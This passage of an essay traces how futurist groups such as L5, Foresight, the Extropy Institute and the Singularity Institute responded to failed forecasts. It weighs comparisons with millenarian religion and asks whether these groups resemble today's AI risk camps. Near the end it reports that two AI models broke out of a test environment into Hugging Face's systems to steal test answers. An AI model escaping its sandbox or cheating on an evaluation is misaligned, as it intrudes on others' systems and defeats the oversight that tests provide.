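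Defenders of the theory add that it never predicted belief would always intensify. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reposted article by psychologists who work on dissonance, points out that the 1956 book set five conditions for this to happen. Believers must hold the belief deeply, have taken steps for it that are hard to undo, and have other believers around them. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers must recognise that events have done so. Few of the futurists' forecasts met the last two conditions, so even a sound version of the theory would predict little about how the futurists responded when their forecasts failed.

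### How groups reinterpret a failure

Later researchers looked for a rush to recruit after failed forecasts and mostly did not find one. In one case, about 135 members of a Pentecostal church spent 42 days in fallout shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had been victorious, and they shouted that they had. They made no special effort to convert anybody, though reporters were there to listen. They reread their prophecies and decided that God had never predicted an attack and had been testing them.

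Melton (1985) argues in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that religious groups seldom admit that a prophecy has failed. They meet, pray and encourage one another, which he calls reaffirmation. They also "spiritualize" the prophecy by deciding that it came true in a way nobody could see. His best-known example is the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Their leader, William Miller, confessed his error, but a follower named Hiram Edson concluded that the date was right and that Christ had entered a sanctuary in heaven that day instead of coming to Earth. The Seventh-day Adventists grew from the believers who accepted this explanation.

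Melton thought outsiders overrate the importance of predictions. A group also has friendships, rituals and a much larger set of beliefs holding it together, so it can survive a failed prediction. But his evidence that groups usually survive is thin. Kelly checked the five cases Melton offered and found that two of the groups fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and the fate of another could not be verified.

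In a companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, because scholars can study a group that still exists far more easily than one that dissolved. Even in the published cases, the most common outcome was the end of the group. Groups that took their prophecies from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on a leader's revelations. A Millerite who lost faith in Miller's arithmetic could still believe the Bible, just as a space enthusiast who lost faith in O'Neill's launch prices could still accept his physics, because the structural soundness of a rotating cylinder doesn't depend on the price of a launch.

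### Six ways to respond

Melton also reports the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt's shorter list of responses: a group can set a new date, blame something for the delay, or claim that the prophecy came true. Futurists have more choices because they can also change what they are working on. None of the six responses below is dishonest in itself.

| Response | Example | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
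| Move the date | Enthusiasts put advanced nanotechnology 20 years away in 1995 and again in 2005 | New evidence shows how much longer the work will take |
| Weaken the claim | Drexler replaced free-living assemblers with fixed factories | The new claim is still worth testing |
| Change the goal | The Singularity Institute turned from building AI quickly to making it safe | The old goal was dangerous or impossible |
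| Move to another technology | Keith Henson turned from power satellites to assemblers | The new technology has better evidence behind it |
| Close or merge | L5 and the Extropy Institute | The group can do little more by itself |
| Admit error | Yudkowsky on whether superintelligence would be safe | The person identifies the assumption that failed |

### Four organisations

The L5 Society had promised to disband at a mass meeting in space. Instead, in March 1987, it merged with the National Space Institute, a more conventional group founded by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, to form the National Space Society. O'Neill's earliest date for a first colony, 1988, had not yet passed. But the power satellites had lost their funding, and NASA had not flown a Shuttle since it lost *Challenger* in January 1986, so nobody could have expected a colony the following year.

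The merged society still campaigns for people to live in space, but it has dropped the timetable. In May 2019 Jeff Bezos, who had been a student at Princeton while O'Neill taught there, presented giant rotating habitats as a long-term aim for his rocket company, Blue Origin. He left later generations to build them. His claim is weaker than O'Neill's and much safer, because nobody now alive is likely to see it fail.

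Foresight's retreat took longer and is better documented. By 2005, according to the Foresight Institute, its advocates had identified the lack of a clear path from existing laboratory work to advanced nanotechnology as a major problem. Critics had been telling them much the same thing for fifteen years. The advocates responded to the problem with the 2007 roadmap. From 2005 to 2008 the institute, which had by then added "Nanotech" to its name, also published a weekly digest on how ordinary nanotechnology might provide clean water, clean energy and better health. It continued to promote advanced nanotechnology as a distant goal.

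In January 2010 Foresight's president, J. Storrs Hall, looked back on the "neat, clear vision" of 1989. He said that the reality was "shaping up differently from the neat visions of those times", but insisted that it was still taking shape. He was speaking at a conference on combining molecular manufacturing with artificial general intelligence. Foresight later held workshops on AI, medicine and energy, and in 2017 it held events about blockchains. It now also supports work on longevity, neurotechnology and AI safety.

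Foresight's own history describes its founding purpose as "a web of emerging revolutionary technologies", which would make the new programme a return to the old one. *Engines of Creation* partly supports this, since it had chapters on AI and life extension. But the same history says that Foresight's "primary concern has always been" atomically precise manufacturing. A mission broad enough to include whatever is advancing fastest can hardly fail, and it gives members little reason to ask why the original technology fell behind.

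The Extropy Institute is the only one of the four that claimed success and stopped. In *Extropy Institute's Future*, its president, Vita-More (2006), told the mailing list on 3 May that the closure was part of a new strategic plan. Extropy Institute's *Support our future* gives the board's reason, that the mission was "essentially completed". The achievements it lists are the magazine, the principles, five conferences, the email lists, media appearances and a 2004 summit on opposition to new technology, but no technologies. The board judged the institute by whether it had spread its ideas, and by that measure it had done well for a group that began with fifty photocopied magazines.

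Members had hoped for more, including a way to avoid dying. A libertarian blogger put "victory" in quotation marks in History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006). Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006), a sympathetic comment from the life-extension movement, called the announcement "post-hoc", presumably because much of the activity had already moved elsewhere. The World Transhumanist Association was by then the larger organisation. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* reported that the institute planned to promote the "proactionary principle", More's proposal that people should weigh what would be lost by restricting a technology as well as the risks of allowing it.

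The institute therefore seems to have closed more because it had run out of things that only it could do than because its forecasts had failed. Its members carried on after it closed. Max More ran the cryonics organisation Alcor for most of the 2010s, and the Extropians' discussion list continued.

The Singularity Institute changed most, and it changed before its forecasts came due. Yudkowsky decided in 2002 that his earlier designs would have been fatal. He was responding to an argument rather than a missed forecast, since the earliest date he had given for superhuman AI was still three years away. Late in 2012 the institute handed its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The new name dropped "Singularity", the word that most suggested a prophecy, and described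 the staff's work, which was mathematical research on making advanced AI safe.

In December 2020 the institute announced that the main research programme it had started three years earlier had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their priority. Such an admission is rare in this history. The institute had been founded to build superintelligence as soon as possible, but early in 2024 it put its main effort into persuading governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. It gave reasons for each change, though critics may see a group that will do anything except close. The changes also made its work harder to fund and less pleasant to believe in, which would be surprising if they came from a wish for comfort.

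None of the four groups had the burst of recruiting after a missed date that *When Prophecy Fails* describes, and L5 grew most while its hopes were still fairly fresh. The four also don't fit Kelly's finding that groups usually die, since three of them continue in some form. But by Kelly's own reasoning, that figure is suspect, because these are the groups people remember and smaller ones left little trace. The typical group probably fared more like the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which had almost no income by 2013.

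### What the leaders wrote afterwards

Drexler gave his fullest public response in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*. He stopped using the word "nanotechnology" for his own proposal and called it atomically precise manufacturing. He repeated his complaint that fantasies about tiny robots and the federal nanotechnology programme had pulled the field away from his idea. He also argued that chemists and protein engineers had made more progress towards it than people realised, under other names. These claims are at least partly true, but they treat the idea as sound and mainly describe what other people did to it. They leave open the harder question of whether the route from proteins to hard machinery was more difficult than he had thought in 1986. He later turned to AI, and in 2019 published a long report at Oxford on how superintelligence might take the form of many separate services.

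Yudkowsky went much further. He has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This is admirably clear and stops people from quoting his teenage opinions as his adult ones, but it also lets him avoid explaining which habits of reasoning produced which mistakes, and whether any of those habits survived. He did explain this in detail for his belief that AI would be safe but, as Ben Garfinkel noticed, apparently not for his early predicted date for nanotechnology.

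The Extropians have looked back on their forecasts more recently, in conversations that Giulio Prisco, another veteran transhumanist, held with Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Lifeboat Foundation's *Our Extropian Future, with Natasha Vita-More* introduces the second conversation by asking whether the group got "the timelines wrong" or whether "the architecture of our thinking" was correct. Both could be true, and the progress of AI gives the Extropians some reason to think so. The question omits the less welcome possibility that their thinking caused the wrong timelines. People who reason from what physics allows, with little attention to who will pay for a technology or what the first experiment would be, will tend to expect things too early in every field.

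Mike Darwin's review of his own 1988 forecasts for medicine may be both the least famous retrospective and the most useful. It deals with particular claims, so readers can learn something from it about how forecasts go wrong.

### Why slow failures teach less

Many of Dorothy Martin's followers were together in one house on the night they learned she was wrong. Believers in assemblers never had a comparable moment. *When Rituals Fail*, a paper on why people keep faith with rituals that don't work, similarly distinguishes dramatic failures from everyday ones. Dramatic failures, such as the Millerites' in 1844, drove many believers away. When a ritual is for everyday problems, people know that it sometimes fails and may doubt it in private, but they seldom challenge the method openly. A missed funding round or a disappointing simulation is this kind of everyday failure.

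Some of this slowness is perfectly rational, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that in 1986 an enthusiast is 80 per cent sure that assemblers are near, meaning that they have a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. Otherwise they are remote, with a chance of 0.5 per cent a year. The initial odds are 4 to 1. After n years without an assembler, Bayes' rule gives

odds that assemblers are near = 4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.995)ⁿ

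| Years without an assembler | Chance that they are near |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 40 | 39% |

The numbers are invented to illustrate a general pattern. A follower who was 80 per cent sure of Martin's flood should have dropped to zero by the next morning. The nanotechnology enthusiast, reasoning correctly, loses about one percentage point in the first year and takes thirty years to reach even odds. By then many of the original believers have retired or died, and newer members never knew how soon their predecessors had expected success.

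Enthusiasts also had encouraging news while they waited for assemblers. In 2016 Fraser Stoddart shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines, nine years after Foresight had given him one of its own prizes. This was a success for Foresight's judgement but weak evidence about assemblers, since Stoddart's machines did not build anything like themselves. When a goal is distant and could be reached in many ways, hopeful people can find some result to count as progress almost every year.

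A group's average confidence can also rise because doubters leave. Imagine ten members, five of them 90 per cent confident and five 40 per cent confident, for an average of 65 per cent. If four of the doubters leave, the average among the remaining six is about 82 per cent, though nobody has become more confident. Yudkowsky described this effect in a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, and used *When Prophecy Fails* as an example. That example has since been discredited, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. When a forecast with a fixed date fails, people leave together and those who stay have to notice, but when members leave one at a time over twenty years, each departure seems to be due to something ordinary, such as a new job or a new baby.

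Conditional forecasts, such as O'Neill's and some of Drexler's, are also easier to excuse. Supporters could correctly say that nobody had tested them. But a community that always accepts this defence will never find out whether its technical judgement was good.

Dates for the intermediate steps would have helped more than dates for the final result. If Foresight's members had each written down in 1990 when they expected protein machines to build tougher machines, they would have known long before 2015 that they were behind schedule, and roughly where the difficulty lay. The institute's Grand Prize came closest to this, because it specified exactly what a winner must build and anyone could see that nobody had won it.

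## Was singularitarianism a form of millenarian religion?

Most research on failed prophecy concerns religious groups, so it helps explain the futurists only if they resemble those groups in relevant ways. Many critics think they do, and some call the singularity a "techno-rapture", after the rapture in which some Christians expect God to lift believers out of the world.

The charge can mean at least three things: that ideas about the singularity resemble religious ideas, that they descend from religious ideas, or that the people who hold them behave like a religious movement. None of these claims implies the others. European universities, for example, descend partly from church schools, but their chemistry departments don't behave like religious movements.

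| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The ideas resemble religion | Close parallels between the two sets of texts | Large differences, or equally close parallels with ideas nobody calls religious |
| The ideas descend from religion | Authors who read, quoted or absorbed the religious sources | A better documented secular origin |
| Believers behave like a religious movement | Worship, ritual, conversion, punishment of heretics | Members who act like those of a club, a company or a research field |

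### Moravec and Kurzweil beside the Book of Revelation

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made the best-known case for a resemblance. He compared early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world with popular books on robotics and AI. His ancient sources included the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters and three Jewish apocalypses (1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch). His main modern sources were Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*.

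Geraci found three elements in both ancient apocalyptic writings and the work of Moravec and Kurzweil: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and transformed bodies for living in it. The ancient writers felt alienated because they believed evil powers made good people suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil blame biology, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.

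The ancient writers expected God to found a kingdom free of evil, where the saved would live forever in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect intelligent machines to spread through space and turn ordinary matter into something that thinks. They expect people to join the machines by uploading their minds and living as software. They think even the dead may return, because a powerful enough computer could simulate them accurately enough for the copies to be as good as the originals.

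Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that events come in a similar order in both stories. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world. In the AI version, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines displace biological life.

These parallels are close, and Kurzweil has joked about them. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a picture of him holding a sign with the book's title, like a street preacher. But a comparison based mainly on popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil uses a narrow sample. It misses most of the disagreement on the Extropians' list and SL4, where people argued about how fast a takeoff would be and whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Views differed even among the authors Geraci read, since the British roboticist Kevin Warwick expected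 people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

In 2010 Geraci expanded the argument into a book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, drawing on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online world where people meet through virtual bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes a visit to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. A survey of robotics enthusiasts found that 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind, which shows that the books had an audience but not how many readers believed them. Geraci accepts that most Western robotics research does not depend on these promises.

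### Looser definitions

Susannah Crockford's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021) defines technological millenarianism more broadly, as the belief that new technology will suddenly bring either a golden age or the destruction of humanity. She identifies forecasting as its central practice, and her examples include eugenics, cryonics and the Raelians, a religious movement that claimed in 2002 to have cloned a human being.

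A definition this broad is useful for collecting cases but not for deciding whether a belief is reasonable. It would also cover anyone who warned during the Cold War that nuclear weapons could destroy humanity. Crockford notices a difference that Geraci's comparison can hide. The ancient writers thought the present order was morally evil, while the AI writers think it is ignorant and inadequate, and they expect evolution and technology to do what God does in the older texts.

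James Hughes, who ran the World Transhumanist Association's surveys, was more interested in how such hopes distort judgement. His chapter *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), begins with distinctions that theologians draw. Premillennialists expect the world to get much worse before Christ returns, and think people can't change the timing. Postmillennialists think people must build a better world themselves. Amillennialists believe that this better world has already begun, through an institution such as the Church.

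Hughes derives four biases from this history: too much optimism, too much pessimism, a fatalistic belief that nothing people do will matter, and a messianic belief that one person, group or project has a unique role. All four can lead people to neglect ordinary politics. Kurzweil fits the optimistic and fatalistic descriptions fairly well, since he insists that technological progress has continued unhindered through wars and depressions. The early Singularity Institute, which planned for a handful of brilliant programmers to save the world, fits the messianic one. The L5 Society, which spent years lobbying Congress, fits these descriptions much less well.

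Hughes thinks a biased belief can still be correct. Fear of catastrophe during the Cuban missile crisis was entirely justified, and one person does sometimes change history. He also thinks apocalyptic anxiety can be useful. Programmers warned that old software that stored years as two digits would fail in 2000. Some people bought guns and generators, but governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and upgrades, and many analysts believe this prevented serious failures.

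Hughes also repeats a suggestion by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that people tend to predict the singularity within their own lifetimes. This bias has weaker support than the others he mentions, because Armstrong and Sotala later looked for it in dated AI forecasts and did not find it.

Hughes was himself a transhumanist, writing in a book that Nick Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford also invited Steve Rayner to speak about prophecies of doom. According to the abstracts for the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, Rayner argued that modern warnings are presented as scientific but keep traditional features, such as a superhuman force and a demand for moral reform. So although Hughes reports that most singularitarians angrily reject comparisons with religion, some people close to them were willing to publish and discuss them.

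### Where did the ideas come from?

Geraci claims that belief in transcendent machines and uploading results from widespread Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs, and doesn't just resemble them. He supports this by comparing the West with Japan, where Buddhism and Shinto allow a made object to be sacred. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced early industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Japanese writers could therefore welcome robots without expecting them to replace humanity or carry it to a new world.

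This comparison suggests that religion affects how people receive robots, but Japan differs from the United States in many other ways. It also doesn't show where Moravec or Kurzweil got their ideas. According to Hughes's chapter, Buddhist scriptures describe a future in which billions of happy people live for thousands of years and trees in the public squares supply whatever anyone needs. If people in many cultures have imagined something like this, a resemblance to Revelation is weak evidence that an idea came from it.

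A few people directly link their forecasts to religious thought. John Smart, who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation in California, often compares his forecast of a linked human and machine intelligence with the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected humanity to unite with God at an "Omega Point". But I. J. Good reached the idea of an intelligence explosion by reasoning about machines that design machines, and Max More said he came to his views through science fiction and libertarianism.

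Apolline Taillandier (2021) offers a political origin instead. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, she studies mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s onward, and identifies three visions of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They rely on different liberal ideas about what drives history: the unlimited freedom of individuals to remake themselves, the power of markets to organise knowledge, and the rational adding up of people's interests over the long term. On her account, transhumanists were trying to imagine unprecedented change in the terms of postwar liberalism.

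The emphasis on markets closely matches the Extropians' principle of Spontaneous Order, and Revelation has nothing comparable. Political history also helps explain why transhumanists disagreed. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions, which range from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. A single religious inheritance would not easily produce that variety. The two accounts are still compatible, because Western ideas of progress may themselves owe something to Christianity.

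Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University, thinks Geraci described the inheritance too narrowly. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali (2019) objects that Geraci writes about "our traditionally religious concerns" without asking whose concerns they are. He thinks this presents a European experience as universal and leaves out race, which he considers inseparable from the history of Western religion.

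Ali's main historical example is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Several writers trace modern ideas of progress, and hopes for an age of pure information, to Joachim's last age. Joachim also identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who fought the crusaders, as an Antichrist figure, and Columbus later held similar beliefs. Ali concludes that anyone who traces AI prophecy to Christian apocalyptic thought must also consider the wars and conquests it helped to justify.

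This is a fair criticism of a history that depends on descent, and Geraci and Robinson welcomed it as a "powerful remonstrance". Ali has less evidence for his further suggestion that talk of existential risk from AI is a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance as others challenge it. Surveys did find that most transhumanists were white and male, but this doesn't show why they worried about AI. Ali himself presents racial anxiety as one influence among others.

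### Did singularitarians behave like a religious movement?

Geraci considers transhumanism a religious movement, although its groups usually call themselves philosophical or scientific. He borrows a definition from the historian David Chidester, who thinks that people practise religion when they work out what makes them human by comparing themselves with superhuman and subhuman beings. Transhumanists do that, but so do animal rights campaigners, who also argue about where humanity's boundaries lie. The definition is wide enough to include groups that have no worship, clergy or ritual.

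The Extropians behaved like a religious group in some ways but not in others. Some took new names, and one remembered "chanting" the principles. But Max More rewrote those principles after members objected, and nobody had to sign up for cryonics.

Geraci also cites Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found in California with support from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. Geraci takes this as a sign of faith in technology's power to save humanity. It may be, but ordinary ambition explains interest in the university at least as well. The university also sold ten-day courses to executives who wanted to know how technology would change their industries over the next five to ten years.

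Way of the Future was a much clearer case of a religion. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded the church in 2015 to promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". It was short-lived and stayed on the fringe. If most singularitarians had wanted a religion of AI, it should have attracted more of them.

### Does the resemblance make the forecasts less likely to be true?

Singularitarians have a strong reply to all of this, which is that a forecast can resemble a religious promise and still be correct. Religious writers promised to heal the sick long before doctors had vaccines, and the vaccines worked anyway. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of a resemblance:

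odds afterwards = odds before × P(looks religious, if true) ÷ P(looks religious, if false)

Resemblance to religion could be strong evidence against a forecast of enormous change only if true forecasts of this kind seldom looked religious, and there is little reason to think that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of false forecasts look religious, because people tend to invent what they long for, and that 60 per cent of true ones do too, because any enormous change divides history into a before and an after. A forecast with a 50 per cent chance of being true would still have a 43 per cent chance after the resemblance was taken into account.

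The resemblance to millenarian religion is a good reason to check how a forecaster reached a conclusion. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* applies philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between technological prediction and prophecy. A technological prediction is about what people can achieve by taking certain steps, while a prophecy is about an event they can't prevent. The paper places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two. Drexler's calculations about assemblers were mostly technological prediction. Kurzweil's claim that progress will continue through any war or depression is much closer to prophecy.

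Singularitarians can also point out that the outcome they foresee is neither guaranteed nor just. Vernor Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, and Yudkowsky's definition of a singularitarian ruled out reliance on destiny and any special reward for believers. An unsafe superintelligence would kill people regardless of their deeds, whereas God in Revelation judges people by them.

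This reply works better for Yudkowsky than for the authors Geraci chose. Moravec and Kurzweil present the change as inevitable, and Moravec warns that an entity which fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Hughes compares this to damnation for people who adopt technology late, though Moravec's victims suffer for being slow rather than wicked.

In his 2020 book *X-Risk*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan draws a related distinction between apocalypse and extinction. An apocalypse completes history and gives it a moral meaning, whereas extinction would be a natural event with no moral meaning and nobody left to understand it. According to Moynihan, people could worry about extinction in this sense only after science had given them reason to think that humanity could disappear and that nothing in nature guaranteed a replacement. Hughes likewise observes that most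 mythical catastrophes lead to renewal. Even in the Norse story of Ragnarok, where the Earth is destroyed, a few gods and people survive into a peaceful new world.

Moynihan's distinction separates fears about AI from older apocalyptic beliefs better than it separates hopes about AI from them. Many people who fear that a badly designed superintelligence would end everything also think a well-designed one could eliminate disease, poverty and perhaps death. The outcome they hope for looks a lot like paradise, although they don't believe disaster has to come first.

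### How critics use the comparison in 2026

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) applies Geraci's argument to people who now warn of AI catastrophe. Thelot describes six stages of a millenarian story: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people have imperfect bodies, technologists promise to free them, workers lose their jobs, a superintelligence threatens everyone, researchers make it safe, and abundance follows. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter more as an expression of ancient anxieties than for policy.

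That conclusion doesn't follow. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment. Asteroids are a real danger, and a government would be foolish to ignore one because the story sounded biblical. The six stages also combine the views of different people. Mostly optimists promise life without bodies and mostly pessimists warn of extinction, so few people on either side may believe the whole story.

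Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list is a good reason to distrust people who predict a specific date. It is weaker evidence against the danger of extinction in general, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

In a larger study, *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for religious language among ordinary users of AI. They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, including r/singularity, r/Transhumanism and r/Christianity. They used a language model to extract 7,857 short religious or spiritual statements, then grouped these into 29 clusters. Users compared the singularity to the end times, ChatGPT to an oracle and prompts to prayers. Some described uploading as an escape from death, and one joked about staying polite so that the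 AI revolution would spare them.

Chereș and colleagues found these texts by searching for phrases such as "worship AI", "pray to AI" and "AI cult", so the sample can't show how common such language is. A joke about AI overlords is also poor evidence of belief. The researchers go too far when they say that the users' own words confirm that the religious comparison arose naturally. They would have needed to compare these posts with a random sample from the same forums, or with posts about another technology.

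Some of the most literal religious claims came from r/Christianity, where users discussed whether joining human brains to AI might create the Antichrist. These users were fitting AI into what they already knew from the Book of Revelation. Their posts are good evidence of how some Christians respond to AI, but very weak evidence of where singularitarians got their ideas.

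## Are these communities a fair reference class for today's AI risk camps?

Past cases help a forecaster only if they resemble the new one in the factors that determine the outcome. Today's AI risk camps share people, arguments and habits with the older futurist circles, as well as a similar story about the future. But the older circles mostly argued about machines that had not been built, whereas AI already exists.

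### What the two periods share

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated superintelligence on the Extropians' email list, and they are still among the best-known writers on the subject. The Singularity Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These communities also have links to AI companies. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met their early backer Peter Thiel through the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit.

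Several arguments carried over from the earlier communities to today's AI risk camps, along with the people. Drexler argued for developing assemblers on the grounds that others would carry on if his side stopped, and leaders of AI companies make much the same argument for building something they consider dangerous. In both periods, many of the loudest warnings came from people who wanted the technology.

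The similarity critics emphasize most is confidence about technology that nobody has built. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought it virtually certain that somebody would misuse nanotechnology, with fatal results, and by 2022 he thought it virtually certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. In both cases, most of the arguments came from a small group of people who read and cited one another, and few outside experts had checked them.

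### Garfinkel's argument about deference

Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* mostly in response to "Death with Dignity", a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's defeat by AI as nearly certain. Garfinkel argued only that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

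Garfinkel's clearest evidence was Yudkowsky's early dates for the arrival of nanotechnology and AI. He also cited Flare, a programming language that the Singularity Institute began in 2001 to help it build an AI. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Another example was Yudkowsky's forecast, in his 2008 debate with Hanson, of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little computing power writes a program that rewrites itself and takes over the world. Garfinkel admitted that this forecast has not yet been settled, but thought Yudkowsky's reasons for it had been far too weak to justify his confidence.

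Garfinkel labelled his examples "cherry-picked", and after a long argument in the comments he explained how he had chosen them. Some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He had meant to argue this, but then realised that he had used whichever examples came to mind first and that a fuller search would probably turn up better forecasts. He also conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about deference, and that he should perhaps have offered the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

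One of the defenders' three main replies was that Yudkowsky had been about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and that holding it against him was like digging up a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that teenagers seldom start an organisation and spend years working on the ideas in their school essays. Another commenter counted this work in Yudkowsky's favour, thinking better of someone who acts on an alarming belief than of someone who holds one and does nothing.

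Defenders also pointed out that the institute had called its 2001 date for AI "only a guess". It had, and Garfinkel should have quoted that, but Yudkowsky sounded much more certain in his emails that year. Yudkowsky has since brought up the forecasts of "a certain teenaged futurist" and said that in 1999 almost nobody put probability distributions on such things. That is a fair description of most futurists, but a less accurate one of the Extropians' list, where Hanson had been promoting betting markets for years.

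The most serious objection was that Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's successes. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that most people without a mixed record have never made a big claim, and that in a new field such a record "is the price of entry". Yudkowsky had taken the risk from AI seriously long before most researchers did, and many of them had since moved towards his view. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and assigning accurate probabilities to them are different skills. The physicist who first proposed the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics would not necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true. Excessive confidence can also lead someone to adopt a view before others do.

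Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, used work to prevent pandemics that could end humanity as an example of why the exact probability matters. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, that work can make a difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it can make a difference in half of them, so it is 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo said that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's literal numbers. He suggested assuming that they are, say, twice as high as they should be, and then giving the corrected worldview a good deal of weight.

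Ngo's advice makes sense for someone deciding which ideas to study, and Garfinkel's for someone who needs a numerical estimate of the risk. In making that estimate, Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast does count against him, because it is so similar to his view of AI risk, but only modestly, because it is a single forecast he made when he was very young. It bears only on his own confidence, and doesn't affect the estimate of a researcher who reached a worrying conclusion without relying on his.

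### The same record counts against optimists

The earlier futurist communities predicted abundance at least as confidently as catastrophe, above all from molecular assemblers, yet critics usually compare them to people who fear an AI catastrophe. Anyone who counts the absence of grey goo against today's pessimists should also count the absence of nanofactories against people who expect AI to end scarcity.

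Optimistic forecasts can also become bolder between draft and publication. Around 2008 Hanson wrote a magazine article on the economics of a singularity. In the published version he expected a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He said this was a bit too bold and that in his last draft he had written only that a change "just as dramatic" might come.

People can doubt optimistic dates without feeling any safer. Scott Aaronson thought the singularity was further off than Kurzweil did, but he was also much gloomier about human history. In *The Singularity Is Far* he described human progress as "a few fragile and improbable victories" and feared that this time people might leave no survivors to start again. He admitted that temperament shaped his view as much as it shaped Kurzweil's.

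### What is different now

Unlike assemblers and space colonies, AI systems are already widely used, so researchers can test them and others can see their failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own. The incident was far less serious than human extinction, but people debating grey goo never had any incident to examine.

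Concern has also spread well beyond one subculture. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and the total soon passed 1,200. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

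The letter is good evidence that many insiders take the risk seriously, but almost no evidence for Yudkowsky's near certainty. The signatories asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, and did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent could sign it.

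Most employees did not sign either. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's tally, which compares the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
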